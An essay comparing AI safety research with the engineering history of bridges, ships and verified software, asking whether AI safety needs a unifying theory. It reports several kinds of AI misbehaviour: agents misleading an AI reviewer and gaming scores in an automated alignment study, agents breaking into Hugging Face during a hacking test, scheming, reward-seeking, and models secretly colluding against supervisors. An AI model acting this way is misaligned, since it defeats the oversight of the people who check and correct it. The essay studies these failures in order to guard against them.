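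Attempts to define corrigibility mathematically have not settled whether it has a single core. Harms proposed a formula that scored an AI by the difference between two imagined cases. He later realised that the AI could raise its score by making the second case as bad as possible, and that this was the case resembling real life, in which people act on their own values. The formula would have rewarded the AI for ruining the world, and none of the researchers who had read it seemed to have noticed. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* reports a proof of corrigibility for the off-switch game, a simplified model in which an AI can either let a person turn it off or stop them. Nayebi's agent has five separate goals in strict order of priority, including deference, truthfulness and having little impact on the world. This is some evidence against a single core, though a later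 theorist might derive the five goals from one principle.

Gillen's more important objection is to the plan of making an AI roughly corrigible and then improving it through testing. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, he argues that developers will fix every problem they can see and then have none left to learn from. The easiest way to fix bad behaviour is to train the AI against examples of it, but when the behaviour disappears, developers can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the AI to pass the test. Some problems may not exist yet. An AI could abandon a habit of deferring to people once it starts to examine and improve itself, much as a student whose habit of hard work pleases her teachers may drop it years later when she asks herself whether she cares about the work.

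Gillen compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship that the builders can test only on a lake. They can fix leaks and poor handling by trial and error, but they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake to know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. He grants that each problem developers fix improves their chances, but thinks the benefit soon levels off. Harms has since accepted that without better theory, tests will probably stop being informative long before an AI is reliably corrigible.

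Gillen uses the ship as an illustration and says in a footnote that he knows nothing about shipbuilding. The welded ships of the Second World War partly support him, because the builders' tests and calculations didn't predict the fractures. But the Schenectady broke in two at its dock, so a better theory of ocean storms would not have saved it. Shipbuilders also learned much of what they needed from ships that had cracked in service. Gillen could reply that AI developers can't count on learning from failures in this way.

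### Guaranteed safe AI

Another group of researchers wants to avoid relying on tests by proving that an AI is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a system with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which checks that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

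One example is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model describes how genetic sequences relate to disease. The specification requires the AI to reject any sequence that somebody could use to make a pathogen, and the verifier checks that the risk from each approved sequence is below a set limit. Ideally, the verifier proves this, but if that is too hard, it may give an upper bound on the probability of harm instead.

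Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the methods used on the seL4 kernel from programs to the world around them, which is much harder. The seL4 proof required a description of only a processor and some software. To guarantee the safety of an AI that gives medical advice, developers would need a model of the human body and a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that both are difficult. They offer three replies to the objection that physical and social systems are too complex to model accurately enough.

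They first point out that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, an AI that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is the same arithmetic as Lusser's law. If ε is 1 in 100,000, the AI has at least a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed chance falls to 37%. The formula is correct, but using it requires a value for ε, which may be unknown for a new kind of situation. Hansson's analysts had the same difficulty with the unsinkable ship.

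They also suggest that developers needn't predict what people will do. The model could list everything a pedestrian might do, and the verifier could check that a self-driving car is safe in every case. This avoids false precision, but it can make the guarantee very restrictive, because a car that must be safe no matter what pedestrians do would have to stay parked.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But an AI might understand the world well enough to cause one disaster without anyone having a model that covers every possible disaster. Its knowledge might also be in a form that people can't read.

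Their last reply is the most convincing. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model means writing them down, where regulators and critics can challenge them. The bugs that Fonseca's team found in verified systems came from false assumptions, which supports this point. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee a specification, then presumably no other method can guarantee it either. That may be true, but engineers have often reduced dangers without a guarantee, as they did by adding dampers to bridge cables.

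Dalrymple and colleagues give theory too much credit for making bridges safer. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. A USENIX slide gives a similar figure, but it is rough and covers only iron truss railway bridges. Theory helped, but poor supervision and neglect of existing theory contributed to several famous collapses. Inspection, better materials and design codes must also account for some of the improvement.

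Dalrymple and colleagues are more careful about testing and redundancy. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is only just true, since 95% confidence would take about three million miles by the calculation Butler and Finelli used for aircraft software. They also state that engineers can multiply the failure rates of two safeguards only if the failures are independent. They recommend defence in depth, with tests, monitoring and a backup system that takes over if the world stops matching the model. They think proof is necessary for the most dangerous systems, but they don't expect it to replace all other methods.

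The largest attempt to carry out these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has narrowed its aims. The programme originally aimed to develop a general-purpose process in which specialised AI systems would use its mathematical tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems improved so quickly that it made more sense to expand the tools. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists the work on the general-purpose process as cancelled. According to ARIA (2026), Dalrymple led the programme for almost three years before Nora Ammann took over, and he is now its technical adviser.

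In *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan for the programme, Ammann recalls that the 2024 version aimed to show that frontier AI could be useful in safety-critical industries. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. This is a sensible place to start, because much of the harm happens inside computers, where it is easier to specify. But the programme won't soon show whether anyone can build a good enough model of a hospital or an economy. ARIA says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged.

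### Many partial methods

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, doubts that any single idea will make AI safe. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he writes that AI safety, like computer security, will require defence in depth and a lot of work on infrastructure. He also rejects the idea that good behaviour can be derived from a few principles, because countries don't govern themselves that way. American laws and regulations fill hundreds of thousands of pages, and courts settle the contradictions. Barak wants AIs to follow detailed specifications and, where these have gaps, to do what ordinary people would consider reasonable.

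He thinks developers put too much effort into making models refuse dangerous requests and too little into detecting the people who make such requests. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If a monitoring system notices only 1 dangerous request in 100, that person also has a 63% chance of being caught. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. Someone who finds a way of asking that the monitor never notices could ask as often as they like.

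Barak gets his history largely right. He says that airliners have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. These figures roughly match Barnett's for deaths per boarding. Barak uses the example mainly as a warning, because he expects AI to become extremely capable within a few years and doubts that there will be 50 years to learn. His example from computer security is MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and had practical attacks by 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Cryptographers had found the flaw through theory, but others were slow to act on it. The case supports Barak's point that safety needs infrastructure, but it doesn't show that theory is unimportant.

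Barak's disagreement with Gillen and Yudkowsky depends less on history than on what future AIs will be like. Barak expects them to be largely scaled-up versions of today's models, so he thinks researchers can learn a lot from current systems and should doubt any method that shows no sign of working on them. Gillen and Yudkowsky expect the most important failures to appear only in much more capable systems. If they are right, a method's good record on today's models is weak evidence that it will keep working.

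The AI researcher Beren Millidge also argued in 2023 for combining many imperfect methods, as bridge engineers do. They use large safety margins and arrange the parts so that others can carry the load if one fails, rather than trying to build an indestructible bridge. Similarly, Millidge would train an AI to have good goals, and also limit its abilities and contain it in case the training fails. If these safeguards failed independently, each one added would make a disaster much less likely.

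Millidge admits that it is too optimistic to assume that safeguards fail independently, since a powerful AI might defeat all of them at once. But he argues that the AI wouldn't know which safeguards its developers had installed, and that some of them would make it less capable of attacking the others. This would help against a deliberate attack, but safeguards can also fail together by accident, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

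Millidge is right about how engineers make bridges safe, but he leaves out the theory they use. Engineers need the theory of plasticity, or something like it, to know whether spare members will share a load or break one after another. He also says that people don't build provably secure computer systems because it is too expensive or impossible. That was a fair description of most software in 2023, but the seL4 team had proved important properties of a working kernel in 2009, and AI has since made such proofs much cheaper. He acknowledges that even a program proved secure can't protect a company from an intruder who tricks its staff.

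Roman Leventov argues that human values are too complex for any one mathematical theory, so researchers should develop perhaps five to seven existing theories and use them together. In his hypothetical example, one theory covers 90% of what matters, a second raises this to 95%, and a third to 97%. He bases this on general engineering practice, in which teams add checks until everyone with a stake in the system is satisfied, rather than on the history of a particular field.

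Leventov's percentages rise only if each theory covers something the others miss. He thinks it very unlikely that all existing theories share a blind spot. The Tacoma Narrows collapse is a reason for caution, because the leading bridge designers of the 1930s did share one. Researchers could check for a shared blind spot by looking for cases that every theory gets wrong, much as Littlewood and Miller measured whether different programming methods had trouble with the same inputs.

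### Safety outside the model

The Dutch engineer Roel Dobbe thinks most of these proposals focus on the wrong thing. His paper *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had just published, for treating safety as a matter of making models reliable. Dobbe argues that safety is a property of the whole system in which people use a model, including its operators, their instructions and the organisation they work for, so nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where people will use it.

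Two of his examples show that a system's reliability doesn't always determine its safety. A face recognition system can become more accurate and do more harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. AI weather forecasts for aviation can be wrong without causing accidents, because airlines update them with new measurements and train pilots to deal with unexpected weather.

Dobbe relies on Leveson's account of accidents and reports it accurately. The Warsaw accident supports his main point. The evidence is weaker for his claim that system safety offers a blueprint for AI. The few experiments comparing STPA with older methods were small, and they don't show that organisations using STPA have fewer accidents.

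He even calls "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction in terms, because nobody can specify the context of a system that people might use for anything. This is a good reason to prefer a simpler, specialised system for controlling a railway, and Ontario Hydro's short shutdown program is a precedent. But safety work on a general model can still be useful. The proof that no program can alter seL4's memory is useful for anything built on the kernel. A reliable finding that a model doesn't deceive its users would be useful in the same way, although each hospital or bank would still have to check the rest of its own system.

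### Arguments that others can check

Hospitals and banks would also need a way to combine evidence about a model with evidence about everything around it. Engineers often do this with an *assurance case*, a broader version of the safety case. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter form for systems that include machine learning. They want each step to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are true.

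Making a safety argument deductive could expose hidden assumptions. An engineer might argue that a train's doors will stay closed while it is moving because a lock holds them shut whenever the controller detects motion. To make this plausible argument deductive, the engineer has to add the claim that the controller detects motion whenever the train is moving. Once the claim is written down, a colleague can ask for evidence, and may remember that wheels can lock on icy rails while the train is still moving.

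An assurance case can include a proof, a test result or a record of past failures, so people who disagree about the value of theory could all use one. It is a framework rather than a theory, since nobody can derive a safeguard from it. For a large AI model, the hardest part would be finding evidence for claims such as "the model will behave in use as it did in testing". A strict argument would at least make it obvious when a developer lacks that evidence.

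Bloomfield and Rushby draw on the assurance of critical systems, and they acknowledge that people often see it as slow, expensive and an obstacle to innovation. They expect greater rigour to help, because assurance could then guide the design from the start. That is plausible, since the seL4 team found that planning for a proof improved their kernel. But regulators relied on safety cases for decades while researchers were still calling for studies of whether they worked, so AI companies that adopt the more rigorous approach should record which flaws it reveals and which it misses.

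## Whether the engineering record applies to AI

A developer who claims that a model will behave in use as it did in testing lacks the kind of evidence bridge engineers have. Steel from one mill behaves much the same in a bridge as in a laboratory, which is partly why engineers can learn so much from a few tests and a theorem. The older fields had several such advantages when they developed their general theories, though none had all of them.

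| Condition | Reliability engineering | Structural safety | Software safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things keep failing in the same ways | Mostly, until makers change the parts | Yes, for a given material | Yes, for a given program |
| Failures happen often and people survive them | Yes, for mass-produced parts | In laboratories, but seldom for whole structures | Yes, for everyday programs |
| People can write down what the system must do | Usually | Yes | For kernels and compilers, but less so for aircraft controls |
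| Nothing works against the safeguards | Mostly | Mostly | Only until an attacker arrives |

Three fields are too few to prove that these conditions led to the theories, and someone who already knows the history can easily choose conditions that fit it. Still, theory tended to work best where the conditions held. The lower-bound theorem is reliable for ductile steel, and the seL4 proof covers a small program whose requirements people could write down. Leveson's account of accidents, which has to cover companies and governments as well as machines, remained a framework.

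### Whether the next model will fail like the last one

Engineers could use small metal samples to calculate how fast a crack would grow in a wing, because cracks follow the same law in both. AI companies, however, replace their models so often that a finding about one may be out of date within a year. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason for changing the organisation's priorities. Apollo used to concentrate on testing models for *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. It now prioritises studying how scheming arises, because tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

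Training methods may change more slowly than the models themselves, so a theory of training could stay useful for longer. The evidence on this is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat this on Olmo 3, a well-documented open model, and did not find the effect. One attempt, made during a course, can't settle the matter, and Olmo's training may have differed in some important way, though nobody yet knows which differences are important.

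Repeated failures are much easier to study in AI than in the older fields. Researchers can copy a model exactly, run it a million times and change one thing between runs, usually without hurting anybody. Wöhler had to build machines to bend metal until it broke, and aircraft investigators had to put a whole Comet in a tank of water to test it.

Yudkowsky replies that this advantage disappears when researchers most need it. A weak AI may behave well because it couldn't get away with anything else. An AI strong enough to overpower people would be in a situation that no earlier model had faced, and developers can't safely recreate that situation as a test. If they have misunderstood its goals, they may not get a second try. Other engineered systems, such as spacecraft, have also had to work the first time. Engineers could test most of their parts in realistic conditions, but NASA still lost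 the Mars Polar Lander.

People who expect AI to develop more gradually can answer that dangerous abilities are unlikely to arrive all at once. A model that is almost able to escape human control may try and fail, which would warn people of the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The attack was serious, but people survived and could study it.

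Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of an AI that talks to users, and apologises for disobeying them, doesn't seem to control the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who probably believed his own friendly reassurances and learned of the invasion of the Soviet Union only hours before it began. The argument is useful to anyone who relies on a model's promises, but it is limited to current AIs, and later ones may work differently.

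The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the failures people survive will resemble the ones they wouldn't survive. Engineering history has examples of both. Fatigue cracks like the Comet's were also a danger in later airliners, so the lesson carried over. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge learned from earlier bridges that were too heavy and stiff to reveal the danger. The Hugging Face attack makes it more likely that some warning would come before a disaster, but it doesn't show that the warning would be enough.

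### Requirements and opponents

Developers can write down some of what an AI must do, such as never telling users something it knows to be false, and then test for it. But a model that passes may still have the wrong motive. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains this by separating two ideas that people often confuse. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score through actions the designers didn't intend. *Reward-seeking* means working out what will earn a high score and then doing it.

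A reward-seeking model might do a programming task properly only because it predicts that the grader would probably catch it cheating. Its behaviour meets every requirement, but it might cheat if it predicted that nobody would check. Bridge designers don't have this problem, because the strength of steel doesn't depend on whether anyone is inspecting it.

The older fields have some experience with people who work against safeguards. Steamboat owners overrode safety valves, and hackers search for the one input that a program handles badly. Failure rates are a poor guide in such cases. Computer security is therefore a closer precedent for AI than bridge building, but the opponent could also be the AI itself, which its developers have trained and given access to their own computers.

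### Seven techniques and what could defeat them

An opponent who finds one weakness in every safeguard can get past all of them, however many there are. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a paper first released in 2025, look for such weaknesses in seven alignment techniques:

- *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely
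- *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), in which another AI rates the answers according to written principles
- *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- *debate*, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge
- *representation engineering*, in which researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty
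- *iterated amplification*, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs and uses the combined result to train a stronger one
- *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that explains and predicts things but has no goals of its own.

Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification, perhaps debate |
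| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate, perhaps Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AIs secretly cooperate against their supervisors | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate, perhaps Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
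| Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training for good behaviour has dangerous effects in new situations | All except Scientist AI |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheapest to use, but five of the seven conditions could make all three fail. A company that combines them may therefore have much less protection than it thinks. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because only the last condition could make both fail. But Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general model trained by debate, and nobody has shown that the two would work well together.

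The analysis can't show how often the techniques would fail together. Dung and Mai reasoned from published research, ran no tests and call their work exploratory. An entry in their table means only that a technique has more than a negligible chance of failing under that condition, so a 2% chance and a 90% chance look the same. Some entries are also debatable. The table doesn't mark iterated amplification as prone to fake good behaviour or secret cooperation, but the text says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, which may fail in different circumstances from training.

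Knight and Leveson needed a million tests to measure how often their 27 programs failed together, and AI researchers will need similar testing. The table is still a good guide to what to test first, much as a map of a plant's cables shows where a fire could do the most damage.

### Ten failures and many fixes

The case for separate methods gained some evidence in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, power seeking, *sycophancy* (agreeing with users who are wrong) and *jailbreaks* (tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests).

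For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate check disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents hadn't known about. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because they could keep the best of roughly 150 attempts, while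 the researchers never saw how their ideas performed.

The successful methods look like a toolkit. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods retrained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Methods against jailbreaks combined training with edits to an internal pattern linked to refusing requests. The agents found what worked by trying things and comparing scores, without needing a theory that connected the ten failures.

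Chen and colleagues also tried this on a commercial model, though no longer Anthropic's strongest. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had received some of its alignment training but not most of it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score to 65% on a simulated audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This is encouraging, but Sonnet had been trying to raise that score, so a fresh test would be better evidence.

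The agents can fix failures that people already know how to measure, but they can't predict new ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive further training. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, so researchers who use them to build safeguards will need to guard against the agents as well. Most of the cheating was harmless, such as rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight attempts the agents tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their plans.

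### A theory of what training spreads

Developers could write tests for new failures sooner if they knew which traits training would make more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives a formula for predicting this in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A trait that nobody rewards can spread if it tends to occur in the same answers as something developers do reward.

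Training that rewards only correct answers can also make a model sound confident more often. Suppose a model sounds confident in half its answers, and is right in 60% of the confident ones and 40% of the hesitant ones. If one round of training makes each right answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong one 0.8 times as likely, confident answers become 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 1.04, times as common. Their share rises from 50% to 52%.

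In general, let s measure how much of the trait an answer shows, let ω be the number of times more likely training makes that answer, and let T be the average level of the trait. The change in T is then the covariance of ω and s, which measures how strongly the two go together:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through natural selection. It is exact for any trait that people can judge from the answer alone. Traits inside the model may need another term, because training can change how the model represents them.

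Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. They trained it on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being right. The suggestion was usually right in some runs and usually wrong in others. They measured how much wrong suggestions influenced the model after training. The changes they calculated from the formula closely matched the ones they measured.

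This result doesn't show that the formula can forecast changes, because they calculated ω by comparing the model before and after each round of training. The formula would have fit any change. Reliability engineers have the same problem with Lusser's law, which no accident can refute. To make a forecast, developers would need to estimate the covariance before training and have a reason to think it would last. The formula also cannot predict a trait that the model has never shown, because training would have nothing to make more common.

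A few weeks later, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a related framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They want to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait. Their framework makes the falsifiable prediction that, for a fixed amount of training, a wider variety of tasks should favour strategies that work on every task, such as reward-seeking.

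An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. If a model practises 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them gets about a hundredth of the practice, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can help with all 100. In the toy model, reward-seeking could be very rare at first and still dominate after training if the tasks were varied enough.

Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups. Their paper came out on 3 December 2026, so other researchers have had almost no time to test its predictions on new frontier models. A convincing test would be to publish a forecast of which traits will spread, and by how much, before a company trains its next model. If the prediction about variety is right, companies will face a difficult choice, because varied training probably also makes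 models more useful.

Even if this theory succeeds, it would be a local one. It would explain how reinforcement learning spreads traits but wouldn't help a company stop criminals from using an obedient model. It also wouldn't fix anything by itself, though it could help developers choose which part of training to change.

### Where the next researcher should go

A simple calculation can help to show when theory deserves the next researcher. Its figures are invented for illustration and are not estimates.

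Let p be the chance that a unifying theory of AI safety exists and that researchers find it in time. Suppose n people are looking for it, and that one more would add as much to the chance as the average person has, which is p/n. If they find it, the theory removes a fraction V of the remaining danger. If the new researcher develops another method instead, that removes a fraction c. Theory is then the better choice if:

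(p/n) × V > c, or p > cn/V

If there are 100 theorists, a theory would remove half the danger, and a method would remove a thousandth of it, then p has to be above 0.001 × 100 / 0.5, or 20%. The table shows how this threshold changes.

| Danger removed by the next method | Theory would remove 25% | Theory would remove 50% | Theory would remove 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 100 | Never worth it | Never worth it | Never worth it |
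| 1 part in 1,000 | 40% | 20% | 11% |
| 1 part in 10,000 | 4% | 2% | 1% |

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of finding a theory in time should choose theory throughout the bottom row of the table and nowhere else. The answer depends most on c, the danger removed by the next method. Raising V from 25% to 90% divides the threshold by less than four, while lowering c from a thousandth to a ten-thousandth divides it by ten. That change in c is quite plausible, because c depends on whether the new method catches what the existing ones miss. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, shared mistakes made extra programs much less useful than people had hoped.

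This is useful because researchers can measure how much methods overlap but can only guess at p. The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that the next theorist will add as much as the average one. If the best people are already working on theory, the next may add much less, and the thresholds rise.

An AI agent costs about $4 an hour to run, by Chen and colleagues' figures, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. One more person developing fixes for failures that agents can already measure and reduce probably adds little. They could add much more by finding a failure that nobody measures yet and writing a good test for it, which agents could then use. Agents may also speed up work on theory, but they will have more trouble there if nobody can score their progress.

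### Targets short of a full theory

Researchers can also aim for something between a unifying theory and another method. Based on the calculation, they might start with a theory of shared failures, which would help them estimate c. They could train copies of one model with different methods, try the same attacks on each and count how often the copies fail together. The code and benchmarks that Chen and colleagues have published would make this easier. The methods for sycophancy may well overlap a lot, because almost all of them used the same approach.

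Unusual methods don't always work better. When Chen and colleagues made the agents propose more original methods, the new method for power seeking did much better on simulated audits, but the one for sycophancy did worse. Researchers would have to learn which differences between methods lead to different failures, and they could take their first guesses from a list like Dung and Mai's.

Local theories would take longer to develop, but they could make predictions that no collection of tests can. The theory of cracks covers a single mechanism, yet the US Air Force used it to calculate how long aircraft with hidden flaws would stay safe. In AI, a good candidate for a local theory is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other ways. Researchers first produced it by training models to write insecure code, and later linked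 it to patterns inside the models that correspond to "evil" characters. With a successful theory, developers could predict from a set of training data, before training, whether it would cause this effect.

A better framework would be easier to produce. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues that good science often needs suitable concepts first, and that the language researchers now use for AI models is probably holding them back. He suggests describing models in terms of *cognitive patterns*, computations that become active in particular contexts and influence what an AI does. Even a small change of language can help. For example, Meinke distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, and a developer who confuses the two might stop worrying about a model once it stops cheating.

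Researchers risk adopting a framework because it sounds right, as companies did with safety culture. They could test it first by giving two groups the same records of a model's behaviour, teaching the framework to only one group, and asking both to predict what the model will do in situations they haven't seen.
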